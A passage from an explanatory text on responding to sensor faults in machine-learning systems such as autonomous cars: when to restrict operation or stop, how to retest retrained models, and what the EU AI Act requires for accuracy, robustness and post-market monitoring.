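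The lidar faults were all simulated. A narrow field of view is one possible result of wear in a rotating scanner, so that row is relevant to ageing, but the experiments don't show how the network would respond to a lidar that weakens over several years. The paper also warns that α is not a measure of the lidar's reliability, so engineers can't use it to measure wear. A score of 33 is less than half the normal score, so a car in that state could use its cameras to reach a safe place but shouldn't continue driving normally.

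### Restricting operation or stopping

Restricting a system makes sense when the fault matters only in some conditions. A car with a slightly scratched camera lens may work well by day but not when it faces headlamps at night, so its operator could limit it to daytime driving until it has a new lens. Setting such a limit requires test results for each condition, because an overall error rate doesn't show where the system is still safe.

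Stopping is the right response if the system can't work safely in its present conditions and has no adequate backup. Let p be the probability that a dangerous fault is present, H the expected cost of continuing with it, and C the cost of stopping. Stopping is worthwhile if

p × H > C

If stopping a machine costs £1,000 and continuing with a dangerous fault would cost £1 million on average, stopping is worthwhile when the probability of such a fault is above 0.1%. A car on a motorway should instead slow down, warn the driver and pull over if it can, because a sudden stop can itself cause a crash.

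Engineers can respond in stages. They can restrict the system as soon as the alarm sounds, label a few hundred cases to measure how the change affects performance, and decide on repair or retraining once they know the cause.

### Testing an updated model again

A retrained model can fail where the old one worked. Suppose an update corrects 300 errors in a test set of 10,000 but introduces 200 new ones. The error rate falls by one percentage point, but the new errors might all involve pedestrians at night. Engineers therefore need to repeat the tests for each operating condition and look at the cases that only the new model gets wrong.

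Tests on recordings are not enough for a model that controls a machine. Huang and colleagues withheld a fine-tuned driving model because it left its lane on the test route, even though its error on recordings had fallen. Engineers also have to measure the monitors' confidence thresholds and known error rates again for the new model, because the existing values apply to the old one.

Frequent updates make all this harder. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 warns that continuous improvement can undermine earlier safety testing because the model's behaviour moves away from what engineers tested. One solution is to group changes into occasional releases and test each one fully. The system then runs for longer with a model that engineers know is out of date, so they may have to restrict its use until the next release.

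### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, legally requires some of these practices for "high-risk" systems. These include AI in certain listed uses, such as safety components in electricity supply, and AI safety components of some regulated products, such as medical devices.

Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The data must also reflect the particular setting where people will use the system, as far as the purpose requires. The article doesn't mention worn sensors, but if a product will run for ten years, data from new sensors alone seem unlikely to be representative.

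Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which may be achieved through backup and fail-safe plans. Under Article 72, providers must collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The Act doesn't prescribe a particular statistical test or number of labels for this.

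An update that counts as a substantial modification can require a new conformity assessment, the official check that a system meets the rules. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider planned and documented at the original assessment. A provider that expects to retrain its model as sensors age therefore has good reason to describe the procedure in advance.

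These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as The National Law Review (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own EU safety laws. When the European Commission writes new rules on AI under those laws, it has to take the Act's requirements on data and robustness into account, but it doesn't have to do the same for Article 72, which covers monitoring after sale.
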